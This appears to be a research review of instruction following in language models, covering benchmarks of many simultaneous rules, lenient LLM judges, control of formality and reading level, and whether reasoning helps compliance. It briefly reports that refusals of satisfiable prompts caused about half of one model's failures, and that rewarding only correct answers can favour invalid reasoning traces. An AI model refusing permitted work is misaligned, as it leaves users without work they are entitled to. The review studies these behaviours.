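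Models can follow more instructions at once when the instructions are simple. Kutomanov gave GPT-4o mini a meaningless text and a list of rules for replacing one word with another. The model could follow 37 or 38 rules with 95% of the replacements correct, but only 18 or 19 when every word in the text needed replacing. Vasileva estimates a limit of five or six constraints for reliable performance. The two studies use different measures, but their results suggest that the kind of instruction matters as much as the number.

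The best place to put the instructions depends on the model. Eliav gave models 160 rules, either in the user's message or in the system prompt, which holds a developer's standing instructions to the model. Using the system prompt helped two models, hurt two and made no difference to one.

The order of instructions also has mixed effects. Vasileva shuffled the constraints in each prompt and found that position explained less than 0.5% of the variation in success. In IFScale, models broke later instructions noticeably more often when given 150 to 200 instructions, but their errors were spread evenly at the highest instruction counts. Kutomanov's review also covers an experiment in which models were given lists of 3 to 20 words to include. GPT-4 included early words more often, while Llama 3 8B included late ones more often.

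Sometimes instructions conflict, and the model has to break one. When Vasileva asked for a text that avoided the letter "e" but included the word "telephone", all 15 models favoured the required word over the ban on the letter. A developer with a long list of rules may not notice a conflict until the model stops following one of them.

### When another model does the checking

A program can't reliably judge whether a text has a friendly tone, so researchers often use a language model as the judge. These judges tend to be lenient. Harada and colleagues tested GPT-4o as a judge on instructions that a program could also check. With five instructions, the share of responses that followed all of them was 0.815 according to GPT-4o and 0.574 according to the program. With ten, the figures were 0.657 and 0.213. The judge's error grew with the number of instructions, which hid much of the decline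 that the test was meant to measure.

Goldstein and colleagues compared judges with human annotators on 305 pairs of a constraint and a response. The annotators had rejected 78 of the pairs. When the judge was given the original request and the whole document, it accepted 292 pairs and caught only 10 of the 78 violations. It caught 33 when it was given just the relevant passage and one constraint. They used this second method for their section scores, so the judge probably still missed many violations, and scores such as 0.96 may be somewhat too high. Leniency is unlikely to explain the lower scores on whole texts, because judges were even more lenient with whole documents.

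ComplexIF has a second set of 1,471 tasks with instructions on matters such as tone, persona and audience. A model grades responses on most of these instructions. Models satisfied 90.6% of individual requirements in this set, compared with 37.5% in the program-checked set. Their success rate was still lower on tasks with more requirements, falling from 75.7% with one to three requirements to 28.3% with 15 to 20.

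Changing the judge shifted a model's score by 7.1 points on average, but the judges ranked the models in almost the same order. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest on these tasks, but it also wrote them, supplied the responses used to filter them, and served as one of the three judges. Its absolute score therefore deserves caution, though its lead may still be real.

Programs make mistakes too, often by failing responses that followed the instructions. In an audit of an earlier version of her test, Vasileva found that about 10% of recorded failures were questionable. Most came from responses that obeyed a rule but then broke it by adding a note such as "I avoided the letter 'j'". She later had models mark their final answers so that the programs would ignore such notes. Programs can also pass responses that should fail. Of the responses that passed a requirement to include code blocks, 82.4% had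 left them empty.

### Larger models and newer models

Vasileva's results make it possible to compare models of different sizes and generations. The rates below cover prompts with 1 to 12 constraints.

| Model | Per-constraint rate | All-constraints rate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 44.6% | 11.6% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 46.4% | 12.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 34.0% | 18.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 35.6% | 23.2% |
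| GPT-5.5 | 79.8% | 64.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 55.6% | 31.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 67.0% | 49.6% |

Size helps only a little in these comparisons. The two Llama models belong to the same generation, and the larger has nearly six times as many parameters, but it scored less than one percentage point higher on the all-constraints rate. In ComplexIF, growing Qwen3.5 from 4 to 27 billion parameters raised its score from 14.8% to 22.2%. Letting the 27-billion-parameter version reason before answering added about twice that gain.

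The rise from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5 is far larger. Some of it came from fewer refusals, which made up about half of GPT-5.2's failures on satisfiable prompts and 17% of GPT-5.5's. Excluding refusals raises GPT-5.2's all-constraints rate to about 32% and GPT-5.5's to about 68%, so most of the difference remains. A larger model may explain part of the rise, but OpenAI has not disclosed the size of either model. The gap between the two Claude models is harder to interpret because Claude Opus 4.7 was allowed to write up to four times as much text, including its reasoning. With the same limit as the other models, it ranked tenth instead of second.

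Newer models don't always do better. Claude Sonnet 4.6 barely improved on Sonnet 4.5 in ComplexIF. In Goldstein and colleagues' test, which includes the most recent models of any test discussed here, GPT-5.6 Sol scored below GPT-5.5 on sections and on whole texts. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 also scored below the older Claude Opus 4.8, which reached 0.90 on sections and 0.72 on whole texts. These results are a poor guide to how the even newer Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 and Gemini 4 would score.

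## Can a user set a quality such as formality to a chosen level?

A program can check whether a text meets a word limit or includes a required keyword. But users often want a certain degree of a quality, such as a passage that most ten-year-olds can read or an email slightly warmer than the draft. To measure miscalibration and side effects in such requests, researchers need to score each quality, which they do with a formula or another trained model.

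### Order and amount

When asked to write at several levels of a quality, models are fairly good at getting the levels in the right order. In *Funny or Persuasive, but Not Both*, Labroo, Sheth and colleagues (2026) asked three models of 11 to 14 billion parameters to write texts at five levels of humour, persuasiveness, clarity, politeness, assertiveness or formality. GPT-4.1 compared the five versions in pairs, and the researchers calculated the rank correlation between the requested order and the judged order. The correlation is 1 if the orders match exactly and averages 0 if the request has no effect.

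Qwen3-14B scored between 0.96 and 0.99 for formality, depending on the kind of text. Clarity was harder to control. Llama 3.2 11B scored −0.02 for clarity when it wrote arguments, so asking for more clarity had no consistent effect.

A rank correlation, however, measures only the order of the scores, not their size. If the five versions score 0.90, 0.91, 0.92, 0.93 and 0.94 for formality, the correlation is perfect, but a user who asked for the lowest level still gets a very formal text.

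In *A Closed-Loop Control Architecture for Reliable Constraint Satisfaction in LLM Text Generation*, Zhou, Siddeeq and colleagues (2026) asked gpt-5-mini, grok-4.1-fast and gemini-3-flash for reading passages of a set length at one of five difficulty levels. Each level was a range of US school grades, and a passage's grade was the average of four readability formulas. The easiest level was grades 6 to 8 and the hardest was grades 14 to 20.

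On average, the passages were within 7 to 12% of the requested length, but only 21 to 32% fell in the requested range of difficulty. The lengths were this close partly because the software asked for extra words at the levels where models tended to write too little, and tried again if the length was wrong.

The models wrote harder passages when asked for harder ones, but they exaggerated the differences. Passages requested at the two easiest levels were about 2 to 3 grades too easy, and those at the two hardest were about 9 to 12 grades too hard.

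### Which levels can a user reach?

A user who misses the target can send another message, so a test should allow for that too. Cheng and colleagues treat a conversation as a control process, a system that someone adjusts through repeated inputs. The conversation begins with a text x_0. At each turn the user gives an input u_t, the model writes a text x_t, and a scorer h converts the text into a number y_t = h(x_t), such as a formality score from 0 to 1.

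The reachable set contains every score that some sequence of inputs can produce from a given opening. The controllable set contains only the scores that a user can reach from every opening. Suppose a user can get stories with a formality of 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8 after the opening "Hi", but only 0.5 or 0.8 after "Good morning". If these are the only openings, the controllable set contains only 0.5 and 0.8. In their experiments, Cheng and colleagues used a looser definition, under which a score is controllable if a user can reach it from at least 90% of openings.

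Nobody can try every input, so they sample inputs at random. They divide the scale into N bins and ignore any bin that a random input hits with a probability below p. The chance that m samples all miss a particular remaining bin is at most (1 − p)^m, so the chance that they miss at least one of the bins is at most N(1 − p)^m. To keep this below a chosen risk δ, the number of samples must satisfy

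m ≥ max(N, log(δ/N) / log(1 − p))

With 10 bins, δ = 0.05 and p = 0.05, the second term is log(0.005) / log(0.95) = 103.3, so 104 samples are enough. The formula is cautious because it assumes nothing about how the model works. In a check with Gemma 3 4B, about 40 samples were enough. Estimating the controllable set means repeating the process from many openings, with more samples for each so that the overall risk stays at 5%. With the researchers' settings and 10 bins, this takes about 60 openings and more than 12,000 conversations.

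These guarantees apply only to the inputs the researchers sample. If they sample requests such as "Generate a story that is 25% formal" and never see a formality score near 0.25, a differently worded prompt might still produce one.

A large reachable set also doesn't mean that a model follows requests. A model that ignored the user and wrote at a random level of formality would eventually reach every level. Cheng and colleagues saw nearly this behaviour when they asked two image generators for pictures with a given colour saturation. The pictures covered the whole range, but the correlation between requested and measured saturation was below 0.1. For this reason, the researchers also measured calibration, or how closely the results matched the requests.

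### Formality in a five-turn conversation

Cheng and colleagues tested whether three models, each with 3 to 4 billion parameters, could write stories at a requested level of formality. A separate neural network scored the stories. When a story missed, a follow-up message gave the model the requested score and the story's score. Without examples, none of the models could reach every level within five turns, and all three tended to write too formally. When the first message included five examples, from 0% to 100% formal, Qwen3-4B and Gemma 3 4B could reach every level by the fifth turn, but SmolLM3-3B still could not.

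A single turn with examples gave more control than five turns without them for Qwen3-4B and Gemma 3 4B, but less for SmolLM3-3B.

Feedback did not reliably bring the scores closer to the target, and they often overshot it. In one conversation, Qwen3-4B was supposed to write a story that was 25.65% formal. Its first attempt scored 12.27%, and after one correction it reached 25.24%. In another, the target was 96.31% and the first attempt scored 99.72%. After being told that this was too formal, the model wrote "Kindly proceed to the designated location at once." Later attempts used "immediately", "without delay" and "at once" again, and the score never fell below 99.6%. The corrections had almost no effect, although the score was only about three points above the target.

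The researchers also compared Qwen models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, without giving them examples. The controllable share of the formality scale kept rising up to 14 billion parameters. Calibration improved most between the two smallest models and levelled off somewhere between 4 and 8 billion.

Even the 14-billion-parameter model missed the requested formality by about 0.25 on average. This is only somewhat better than chance, since two random numbers between 0 and 1 differ by 0.33 on average. A model that gave every story a formality of 0.5 would also miss by 0.25 on average. Labroo and colleagues reported near-perfect rank correlations for Qwen3-14B, using different prompts and scoring. The two results are compatible because a model can put its outputs in the right order while still missing the requested levels.

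Success on one quality did not predict success on another. When the researchers asked for sentences with a given average word length, the controllable share of the scale was 61% for Gemma 3 4B but only 7% for Qwen3-4B, which often wrote stock sentences such as the one about the quick brown fox. Gemma 3 4B did well on formality and word length but could not fully control whether a number was odd or even. All these models are small by late-2026 standards, and the tasks are much simpler than most writing.

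### Separating miscalibration from side effects

To measure side effects as well as calibration, Chang and colleagues describe each text with four numbers from 0 to 1:

- **Reading difficulty** depends on words per sentence and syllables per word.
- **Formality** depends on parts of speech. Nouns and adjectives raise it, while pronouns and verbs lower it.
- **Variety of vocabulary** depends on how soon words start to repeat.
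- **Length** is the number of words.

These numbers make each text a point in a four-dimensional space. The researchers took 64 passages from news articles, novels, Reddit posts and television synopses, and wrote 32 requests for each. Every request specified changes to three of the qualities, with wording such as "slightly more formal" or "much longer". Because such wording is vague, the researchers grouped the scores into matching bands before calculating the errors.

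Let z_0 be the source text, z* the target and ẑ the model's rewrite. The steering error is the distance from ẑ to z*. It has one part along the line from the source to the target and another at right angles to that line:

miscalibration = (part of the error along the line) / ‖z* − z_0‖

side effects = (part of the error at right angles) / ‖ẑ − z_0‖

The first formula divides by the distance the user requested, and the second by the distance the text moved.

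In an example with only two qualities, the source has a difficulty of 0.3 and a formality of 0.4, and the user wants to raise difficulty to 0.7 without changing formality. The model returns a text with a difficulty of 0.6 and a formality of 0.8. Difficulty is 0.1 short of the target, out of a requested change of 0.4, so miscalibration is 0.1 / 0.4 = 0.25. Formality rose by 0.4 when it should not have changed, and the text moved a total distance of 0.5, so the side-effect score is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. The steering error is √(0.1² + 0.4²), or about 0.41. The model made most of the requested change in difficulty, but it changed formality by more than it changed difficulty.

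Larger models had less miscalibration, one part of the error, but their side effects stayed high. Median miscalibration fell from 0.667 for Llama 3.1 8B to 0.455 for Llama 3.1 70B. The lowest median side-effect score, from Llama 3.3 70B, was 0.718, which is like moving about 46 degrees away from the requested direction. The same model's median steering error was 0.452, compared with 0.770 for a baseline that chose levels at random. Larger and newer GPT, DeepSeek and Qwen3 models were also better calibrated, with little change in side effects.

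### Qualities that change together

Many of the side effects follow common associations between qualities. When Chang and colleagues asked Llama 3.3 70B to make a text harder to read, without mentioning formality, the text usually became more formal as well. The model's median steering error was 0.404 when it was asked to move difficulty and formality in the same direction, and 0.535 when it was asked to move them in opposite directions. The largest GPT, DeepSeek and Qwen models they tested also did worse when asked to move the two in opposite directions.

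The formulas don't force difficulty and formality to rise together. A writer can make a text harder without making it more formal by using long sentences full of pronouns and verbs. But in ordinary writing, difficult texts are often formal, and a good text predictor will learn that association. This may not be the whole explanation. In a small analysis of Llama 3.1 8B, many of the correlations between qualities in the source texts had the opposite sign in the changes that the sources and requests did not explain. Chang and colleagues take this as a sign that the model introduces some of the associations itself.

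Naming the second quality in the request does not solve the problem. Labroo and colleagues paired qualities that people can readily tell apart, such as humour and persuasiveness, and asked for a level of each. In stories, adding the second quality lowered the rank correlation for humour from 0.81 to 0.36 for Llama 3.2 11B, but only from 0.92 to 0.90 for Qwen3-14B. The correlation for clarity in stories fell from 0.92 to 0.35 for Gemma 3 12B when the prompt also set a level of politeness. Some of the decline may come from the judge, GPT-4.1, which also had to keep the two qualities apart.

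### Better prompts, more attempts and training

Chang and colleagues first tried to reduce the errors by changing the prompt. Their standard prompt included an instruction not to change anything else. Removing that instruction and adding specific suggestions, such as combining short sentences, lowered Llama 3.1 8B's median miscalibration from 0.667 to 0.444, slightly better than the 70B model with the standard prompt. Side effects remained high with every prompt they tried, including one with an instruction to plan the edits first.

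They then ran a simpler test with only reading difficulty and formality, in which each of 1,024 requests named one quality to change. They compared the original Llama 3.1 8B with whichever of 128 attempts had the lowest steering error, and with versions trained by reinforcement learning, which makes responses that earn a high reward more likely. The main version earned a higher reward for a lower steering error, while a second version's reward depended only on miscalibration.

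| Method | Steering error | Miscalibration | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.300 | 0.986 | 0.147 |
| Best of 128 attempts | 0.210 | 0.683 | 0.121 |
| Trained on steering error | 0.119 | 0.294 | 0.160 |
| Trained on miscalibration only | 0.210 | 0.542 | 0.366 |

These are means, and they are not comparable with the medians from the four-quality test. Training on the full error reduced it by 60% and beat choosing from 128 attempts, while needing only one attempt per request. The improvement came from better calibration. Mean side effects did not fall, and were slightly higher after training. (The paper's text gives 0.121 for the trained model, but in its table that figure belongs to the best of 128 attempts.)

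The original model's mean side-effect score, 0.147, looks better than it should because it includes 135 texts that the model returned unchanged. If those copies all scored zero, the mean for the other 889 texts was about 0.169 (0.147 × 1,024 / 889). The trained model copied none and had a mean of 0.160, so training made little difference to side effects on texts that the models changed.

Training also nearly closed the gap in side effects between requests to move difficulty and formality in the same direction and requests to move them in opposite directions, mainly because results on the same-direction requests got worse. Their average side effects rose from 0.216 to 0.322, while the average for opposite-direction requests fell only from 0.330 to 0.317. Chang and colleagues nevertheless present the smaller gap as progress towards controlling each quality independently.

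The trained model does use some new techniques in individual rewrites. When asked to make a Reddit post more formal but easier to read, the original model turned "i know x from high school" into a sentence about "The individual in question", and its longer words made the post harder to read. The trained model also chose longer words, but it cut the average sentence from 22.5 words to 12.5, which made the text easier to read overall.

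The formulas' scores can be misleading. In another example, the trained model was asked to make a news story less formal and added phrases such as "all like super angry at this guy". The extra words lengthened the average sentence from 23 words to 33 and raised the reading grade from 9.9 to 12.6. The higher grade counted as a side effect, though few readers would call the new version more advanced. When Llama 3.1 8B judged which version was higher on each quality, its choices matched the formulas between 67% and 84% of the time.

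### Letting a program make the corrections

If a formula defines the target, software can measure each draft and use the result to select the next step. Zhou and colleagues built such a system for their reading passages. A program calculates a passage's difficulty and prompts the model to replace words, restructure sentences or do both. The program keeps an edit only if the passage moves closer to the target and retains enough of the original names, numbers and keywords. The process stops when the passage is in the right range or after five rounds.

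In 240 runs with three models, the system reached the requested range 92.5% to 98.8% of the time, in fewer than two rounds on average. It discarded any change that increased the error, unlike the feedback in Cheng and colleagues' conversations.

The comparison with the 21 to 32% for single prompts is not quite fair, because the system started from existing passages instead of writing new ones. It also adjusted each text until the formula gave the target score, and the researchers then measured success with the same formula. They did not test whether people found the passages easier or harder to read. The content check would also miss a change from "increased by 20 percent" to "decreased by 20 percent". The system is still useful when the requirement is a number, such as a publisher's limit on reading grade, but it needs separate checks for everything else.

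### When people write the prompts

In all of these tests, software wrote the requests. A person can look at a result, work out what went wrong and reword the request, which ought to help.

Vafa and colleagues tested this with news headlines. They had a model rewrite a headline in a particular style, then showed a participant both versions and asked them to get the same model to produce the rewritten one. Participants had five attempts and could not use words that appeared only in the target, which stopped them from dictating it. The study had 62 participants, 118 target headlines and five models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B.

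Other people rated the results 2.54 on average on a scale from 1 to 4, and were very satisfied less than a fifth of the time. They judged the fifth attempt closer to the target than the first in 47% of comparisons, with a standard error of 3 percentage points, so there is no sign that practice or feedback helped.

The test is harder than ordinary use in some ways, because most people would accept several different headlines and could normally use the best word. So the test is better evidence that trial and error is unreliable than it is of how often users end up unhappy.

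The larger study of image generators shows how much of the benefit of retrying is luck. Vafa and colleagues had GPT-4o write variations of a participant's first prompt, without giving it the target or any of the pictures. The best variation achieved 52% of the participants' improvement when GPT-4o had as many attempts as they did, and 87% when it had 20.

After an initial prompt, some participants chose between variations that the software suggested, instead of rewriting the prompt. The researchers used reinforcement learning to decide how different the suggestions should be. From first picture to last, these participants improved on average more than twice as much as those who rewrote prompts. The researchers did not test this with text, but the result suggests that part of the difficulty is having to put the goal into words.

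### How much does size help?

The effect of model size is clearest when comparing models from the same family. In the Qwen and Llama families, larger models reached more levels or came closer to the intended amount of change. But calibration on formality stopped improving at a size well below that of the largest Qwen model, and side effects changed little between the 8B and 70B Llama models.

Comparisons across model families are harder to interpret. Labroo and colleagues suggest that Qwen3-14B and Gemma 3 12B beat Llama 3.2 11B because they are larger or better tuned. But Gemma has only about a billion more parameters than Llama, so differences in training are the more likely cause. In Vafa and colleagues' main study, the five models all had average ratings between 2.48 and 2.65.

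A lack of capacity can't fully explain the small models' poor calibration, because small changes to the prompt sometimes helped as much as using a much larger model. Rewording the request improved Llama 3.1 8B's calibration as much as using a model with nearly nine times as many parameters. With five examples and up to five turns, Qwen3-4B had a median formality error of 0.09, compared with 0.25 for the 14-billion-parameter version without examples.

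However, larger models, better prompts and training on the steering error did not remove side effects. None of these studies tested the strongest models of late 2026. The most recent models tested, in Zhou and colleagues' study, were lighter versions such as gpt-5-mini, which still missed the requested reading level at least two-thirds of the time.

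## Do models that reason at length follow instructions better or worse?

Many newer models reason at length before they answer. This helped them follow instructions on the ComplexIF test, but two studies from 2025 found that reasoning made models worse at it.

A reasoning model's output has two parts: the working, called a reasoning trace, and the answer. *Self-Speculation for Faster Reasoning Models* (2026) describes the usual procedure. The model samples the trace token by token until it produces a marker that ends the reasoning, and then samples the answer. If q is the request, r the trace and a the answer, then

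p(r, a | q) = p(r | q) p(a | q, r)

The answer therefore depends on the trace as well as the request, which could help the model follow instructions. If a user wants a product description in exactly 50 words, for example, a reasoning model can write a draft in the trace, count the words and fix the draft before it starts the answer. A model that answers directly can't change a word once it has written it.

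The trace could also make instructions harder to follow, because it can put thousands of tokens between the request and the answer. Training may add to the problem, since developers often reward reasoning models for correct final answers. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) points out that this encourages any trace that helps produce a correct answer, even if its steps are invalid. A correct answer also earns the same reward whether it has 50 words or 80, so this training doesn't teach the model to keep to a word limit.

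### Maths problems with extra instructions

In *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control*, Fu, Gu and colleagues (2025) introduced MathIF, a set of 420 maths problems ranging from primary-school exercises to competition questions. Each problem comes with one to three constraints that a program can check, such as a word limit, a required language or a ban on commas. They used MathIF to test 23 models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters.

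The best model, Qwen3-14B, satisfied every constraint on only 50.71% of problems. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, which was trained to imitate a larger model's reasoning traces, did so on 41.43%, compared with 44.05% for Qwen3-4B. The gap is only 11 problems, but if size determined compliance, the DeepSeek model should have done better, since it has over 15 times as many parameters. Compliance was also lower on harder maths. Qwen3-14B satisfied every constraint on 71% of the primary-school problems and 20% of the hardest competition problems.

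Low scores alone don't show that reasoning is to blame. Fu and colleagues also compared three ordinary assistants with reasoning models that other developers had made by training them further. These are all-constraints rates on IFEval:

| Original assistant | Score | Reasoning model made from it | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 90.4% | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 78.7% |
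| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 81.0% | s1-32B | 58.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct | 80.0% | OlympicCoder-32B | 57.1% |

The researchers then trained four small models on maths. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B satisfied every constraint on 15.95% of MathIF problems. Training it to imitate another model's reasoning traces lowered that rate to 7.86%, while raising its average score on maths tests from 13.6% to 23.1%. Training it instead with a reward for correct answers lowered the rate to 10.48%. Both methods also made the other three models worse at following constraints. But all four models started at 16% or below, so this is weak evidence of how reasoning training affects a model that already follows instructions well.

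### Is the length of the reasoning to blame?

In three models that Fu and colleagues examined, compliance with instructions fell as reasoning traces got longer. But harder problems tend to need longer traces, so difficulty could explain the pattern. To test length more directly, they made a 1.5-billion-parameter model keep reasoning by inserting "Wait" whenever it would have stopped. The share of constraints it followed on primary-school problems fell as the number of insertions rose from two to eight.

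They also trained the same model with different limits on response length. It satisfied every constraint on 19.05% of problems with a limit of 1,000 tokens, 16.43% with 2,000, 16.91% with 4,000, and 14.29% with 8,000. The difference between the shortest and longest limits was 20 problems out of 420.

Repeating the constraint at the end of the reasoning trace had a larger effect. It raised the share of Qwen3-32B's responses that met every constraint from 43.81% to 59.29%, but the share of correct answers fell from 70.00% to 63.81%. The improvement fits the idea that models follow an instruction less reliably when it is further back in the text, but repeating an instruction might help at any distance.

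In *When Thinking Fails*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) told models to reason step by step before answering. This lowered the share of IFEval constraints followed by 13 of the 14 models. Llama 3 8B's share fell from 75.2% to 59.0%, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet's fell only from 90.6% to 90.2%.

As a model generates each token, it gives the earlier tokens weights, called attention, that determine how much each one contributes to the computation. Let C be the set of prompt tokens that state the constraints, and let a_j be the attention on token j at a given layer and step. Li and colleagues define constraint attention as

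α = (1/|C|) Σ_{j∈C} a_j

The average α over the answer's tokens was usually lower when the model had reasoned first. In two models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, the average drop was larger when reasoning had made the answer worse.

Some of this drop in attention is unavoidable, because the attention weights at each step add up to 1 and a reasoning trace takes a share that would otherwise go to the prompt. The larger drop in failed cases is more interesting, but it doesn't show that lost attention caused the failures.

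Li and colleagues compared the length of each reasoning trace with the change in score that reasoning produced on the same prompt. The correlations ranged from −0.18 to 0.15 across models, and most were close to zero. This is evidence against distance or diluted attention as the main cause, since either should make longer traces do more harm.

This conflicts with Fu and colleagues' conclusion that longer reasoning makes models less compliant. Li and colleagues' comparison controls better for difficulty because it compares scores on the same prompts with and without reasoning. But most of their prompts were writing requests, which probably needed much shorter reasoning than competition maths, so the reasoning may not have been long enough to reduce compliance. There is little evidence that length itself is the problem for ordinary requests.

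Checking a finished answer worked better than reasoning beforehand. When Li and colleagues had models review their reasoning and answer and revise if necessary, Qwen2.5-7B's IFEval score rose from 57.7% to 74.3%, above the 63.6% it got by answering directly. Seven of the 13 models with published scores did better with review than when answering directly. But on a second test with more complicated instructions, review lowered scores for 10 of 14 models.

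### Switching reasoning on and off in one model

Some recent models let users turn reasoning on and off, so researchers can test its effect on the same weights. Senthil Kumar (2026), in *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts*, ran this test on IFEval and removed the reasoning traces before scoring. In all five sizes of Qwen3, reasoning lowered the share of responses that met every constraint, by 0.55 to 3.52 percentage points. In Tencent's Hunyuan family, it raised that share by 1.48 to 3.33 points in three models and made no difference in a fourth.

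Although these average changes are small, between 10% and 20% of prompts switched from pass to fail or the reverse in each Qwen3 model. Reasoning raised success by 5.3 points on constraints that require counting or planning across the whole response, such as a word count or the number of times a letter appears. It lowered success by 8.5 points on constraints that a single slip can break, such as avoiding commas or writing only in lowercase.

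Senthil Kumar grouped the constraints after seeing the Qwen3 results, so the split in that family is partly a result of the grouping. But the same groups then showed the same split in all four Hunyuan models, which gained 10.6 to 20.1 points on planning and lost 5.3 to 9.6 points on exact form.

Much of the loss on exact form was related to answer length, since a longer answer has more places for a stray comma. When Senthil Kumar compared only answers of similar length, the loss shrank to about 2 points.

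Models don't seem to fail on planning constraints simply because they forget them. Senthil Kumar used another model to score how closely each trace dealt with the constraint, and this score hardly predicted success. The average score was highest in the 39 cases where reasoning had turned a pass into a fail. In those cases, the model often discussed the rule in its trace but still broke it in its answer.

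Xu and colleagues found much larger gains on ComplexIF. Turning reasoning on raised the all-constraints rate from 16.0% to 28.0% for Qwen3.5 9B and from 22.3% to 37.6% for Qwen3.5 27B. More reasoning also helped OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B, which satisfied every constraint on 23.1% of tasks with its reasoning effort set to high, compared with 16.5% on the medium setting and 12.7% on the low one. With reasoning on, the average Qwen3.5 response grew from about 700 tokens to between 5,300 and 6,100. Xu and colleagues suggest that the models used the extra text to plan around the constraints and check them, but they did not test this explanation.

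A test with business instructions also favoured reasoning, though less clearly. In *The Instruction Gap*, Tripathi, Allu and Ahmed (2026) of Yellow.ai, a business chatbot developer, gave 13 models 600 customer queries with rules on tone, format and permitted topics. GPT-5, a reasoning model, had the fewest violations, at 660. Turning reasoning on in Gemini 2.5 Flash reduced its violations by 9%, from 1,202 to 1,094.

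Tripathi and colleagues write that reasoning models consistently did better than the others, but their results don't support this. Claude 4 Sonnet, with reasoning off, had 731 violations, fewer than Gemini 2.5 Pro, o4-mini, GPT-5 nano and DeepSeek-R1, all of which reasoned. Claude 4 Sonnet was also the judge, which may have helped it.

### Why the studies disagree

The largest losses, which occurred in older reasoning models, probably came mostly from training that neglected instructions, and much less from reasoning itself. The three models in the table above lost 12 to 23 points on IFEval when developers trained them further on reasoning, while Qwen3 lost less than 4 points on the same test when it used its reasoning mode.

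Results also depend on which constraints a benchmark uses. ComplexIF has many constraints on exact position and length, which resemble the counting and planning constraints on which both Qwen3 and Hunyuan improved. IFEval has more types of constraint that a single mistake can violate. In MathIF, the model must use its trace both to solve a difficult problem and to track the constraints.

Some of the harm that Li and colleagues report may come from how they scored responses. They say they scored only the answers, but in one of their examples, the model had to write an Italian haiku without commas, and they counted a violation because its reasoning contained commas, even though the haiku had none. It is unclear how many other cases they scored this way.

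The settings used to generate text can also make reasoning look worse than it is. Xu and colleagues ran Qwen3.5 9B with reasoning at a temperature of zero, which means the model always picks the most likely next token. It got stuck repeating itself and used up its token limit on 73% of tasks, compared with 2% that reached the limit under the developer's recommended settings. Senthil Kumar also generated text this way, as did Li and colleagues, so similar loops may have lowered some of their scores with reasoning.

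The later evidence suggests that reasoning is unlikely to make models worse at following instructions in general. A user who needs an exact count has good reason to turn reasoning on. For a strict rule about form, such as no commas, it is safer to test the model with reasoning on and off, or to have a program check the answer.

### Instructions about the reasoning itself

Users may also want to control the trace, for instance to read it in their own language or to limit its cost. *ReasonIF* (Kwon, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on 300 questions, each with one instruction about how to reason. The models followed the instruction in 15.6% of traces, but 57.3% of the time when it applied to reasoning they wrote in the main response.

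No model ever reasoned entirely in capital letters or in JSON, a structured data format, when told to. Models were better at following instructions about which language to reason in, and DeepSeek-R1 followed all of them. Every other model scored above 27% on these, which is only what a model would score if it always reasoned in English, because 14 of the 52 instructions asked for English.

Telling the models they had failed and letting them try again raised compliance by 16.6 points on average, though every model stayed below 45%. Fine-tuning GPT-OSS-20B on traces that followed the instructions raised its compliance from 11% to 27%, while its accuracy fell from 77% to 73%. Further training raised compliance to 44% but lowered accuracy to 68%.

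Models also have trouble leaving the reasoning out. In *Thinking Inertia*, Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested six models with various instructions to answer directly. Even with its reasoning mode off, DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote out reasoning steps in 99.9% of its responses to open-ended questions. Across five models, a strict instruction to give only the answer raised the share of responses that did so from almost none to about 40%, but it also lowered accuracy by about 15 points, evidently because writing out the reasoning had been helping the models answer correctly.

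Models can reason at length even when told to answer directly, which makes it hard to compare the two. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, told 29 models with public weights to show no working, and the models answered at length a third of the time. The most accurate of the 36 models in the study scored only 2.7 points higher with step-by-step reasoning than when asked to answer directly. When the researchers forced it to answer directly, the gap was 16.0 points. They measured correct answers, but tests of instruction following could underestimate the effect of reasoning, good or bad, for the same reason. Flagship models no longer let users switch reasoning off, so they can't be tested with and without it.

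## What does fine-tuning on instructions change?

The first step in turning a base model into an assistant is usually instruction fine-tuning, which is further training on written instructions paired with good responses.

### How the training works

Developers begin by collecting pairs of instructions and responses. *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) used 1,000 pairs: 750 from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and Reddit, 50 from an existing collection of tasks, and 200 that the researchers wrote.

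Software then joins each pair into a single text, with one marker before the instruction, another before the response and a third at the end. The markers' names hardly matter. *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* reports the same conclusions whether the markers are labelled "A" and "B" or "user" and "assistant".

Training uses the same loss as for a base model, but counts only the tokens of the response. An, Kim and Kim (2024), in *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models*, write the loss for one example as

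L = −Σ_i δ_i log p(t_i | t_1, …, t_{i−1})

where t_i is the token at position i, and δ_i is 1 if that token belongs to the response and 0 otherwise. The instruction therefore affects the predictions, but the model gets no training in writing instructions.

Suppose the instruction is "Name a primary colour" and the response is "Blue." This response has three tokens: "Blue", the full stop and the end marker. If the base model gives them probabilities of 0.3, 0.8 and 0.1, the loss is 1.20 + 0.22 + 2.30 = 3.73. Most of the loss comes from the end marker, because the base model would probably have kept writing. If training raises the probabilities to 0.9, 0.95 and 0.9, the loss falls to 0.26.

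### From control codes to written instructions

Researchers trained models on text that follows a stated condition before instruction fine-tuning existed. Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *CTRL*, trained a 1.63-billion-parameter model on 140 GB of text, with a code for the source in front of each passage. Given the opening "A knife", the model wrote a scene with a scream and a spider under the code "Horror", and a satisfied customer's review under "Reviews". The codes were easy to obtain because they came from information already attached to the text, such as its web address. But users could only ask for things the codes distinguished, and no code stood for a product description under 80 words with the price in the first sentence. Instruction fine-tuning replaces the code with an instruction.

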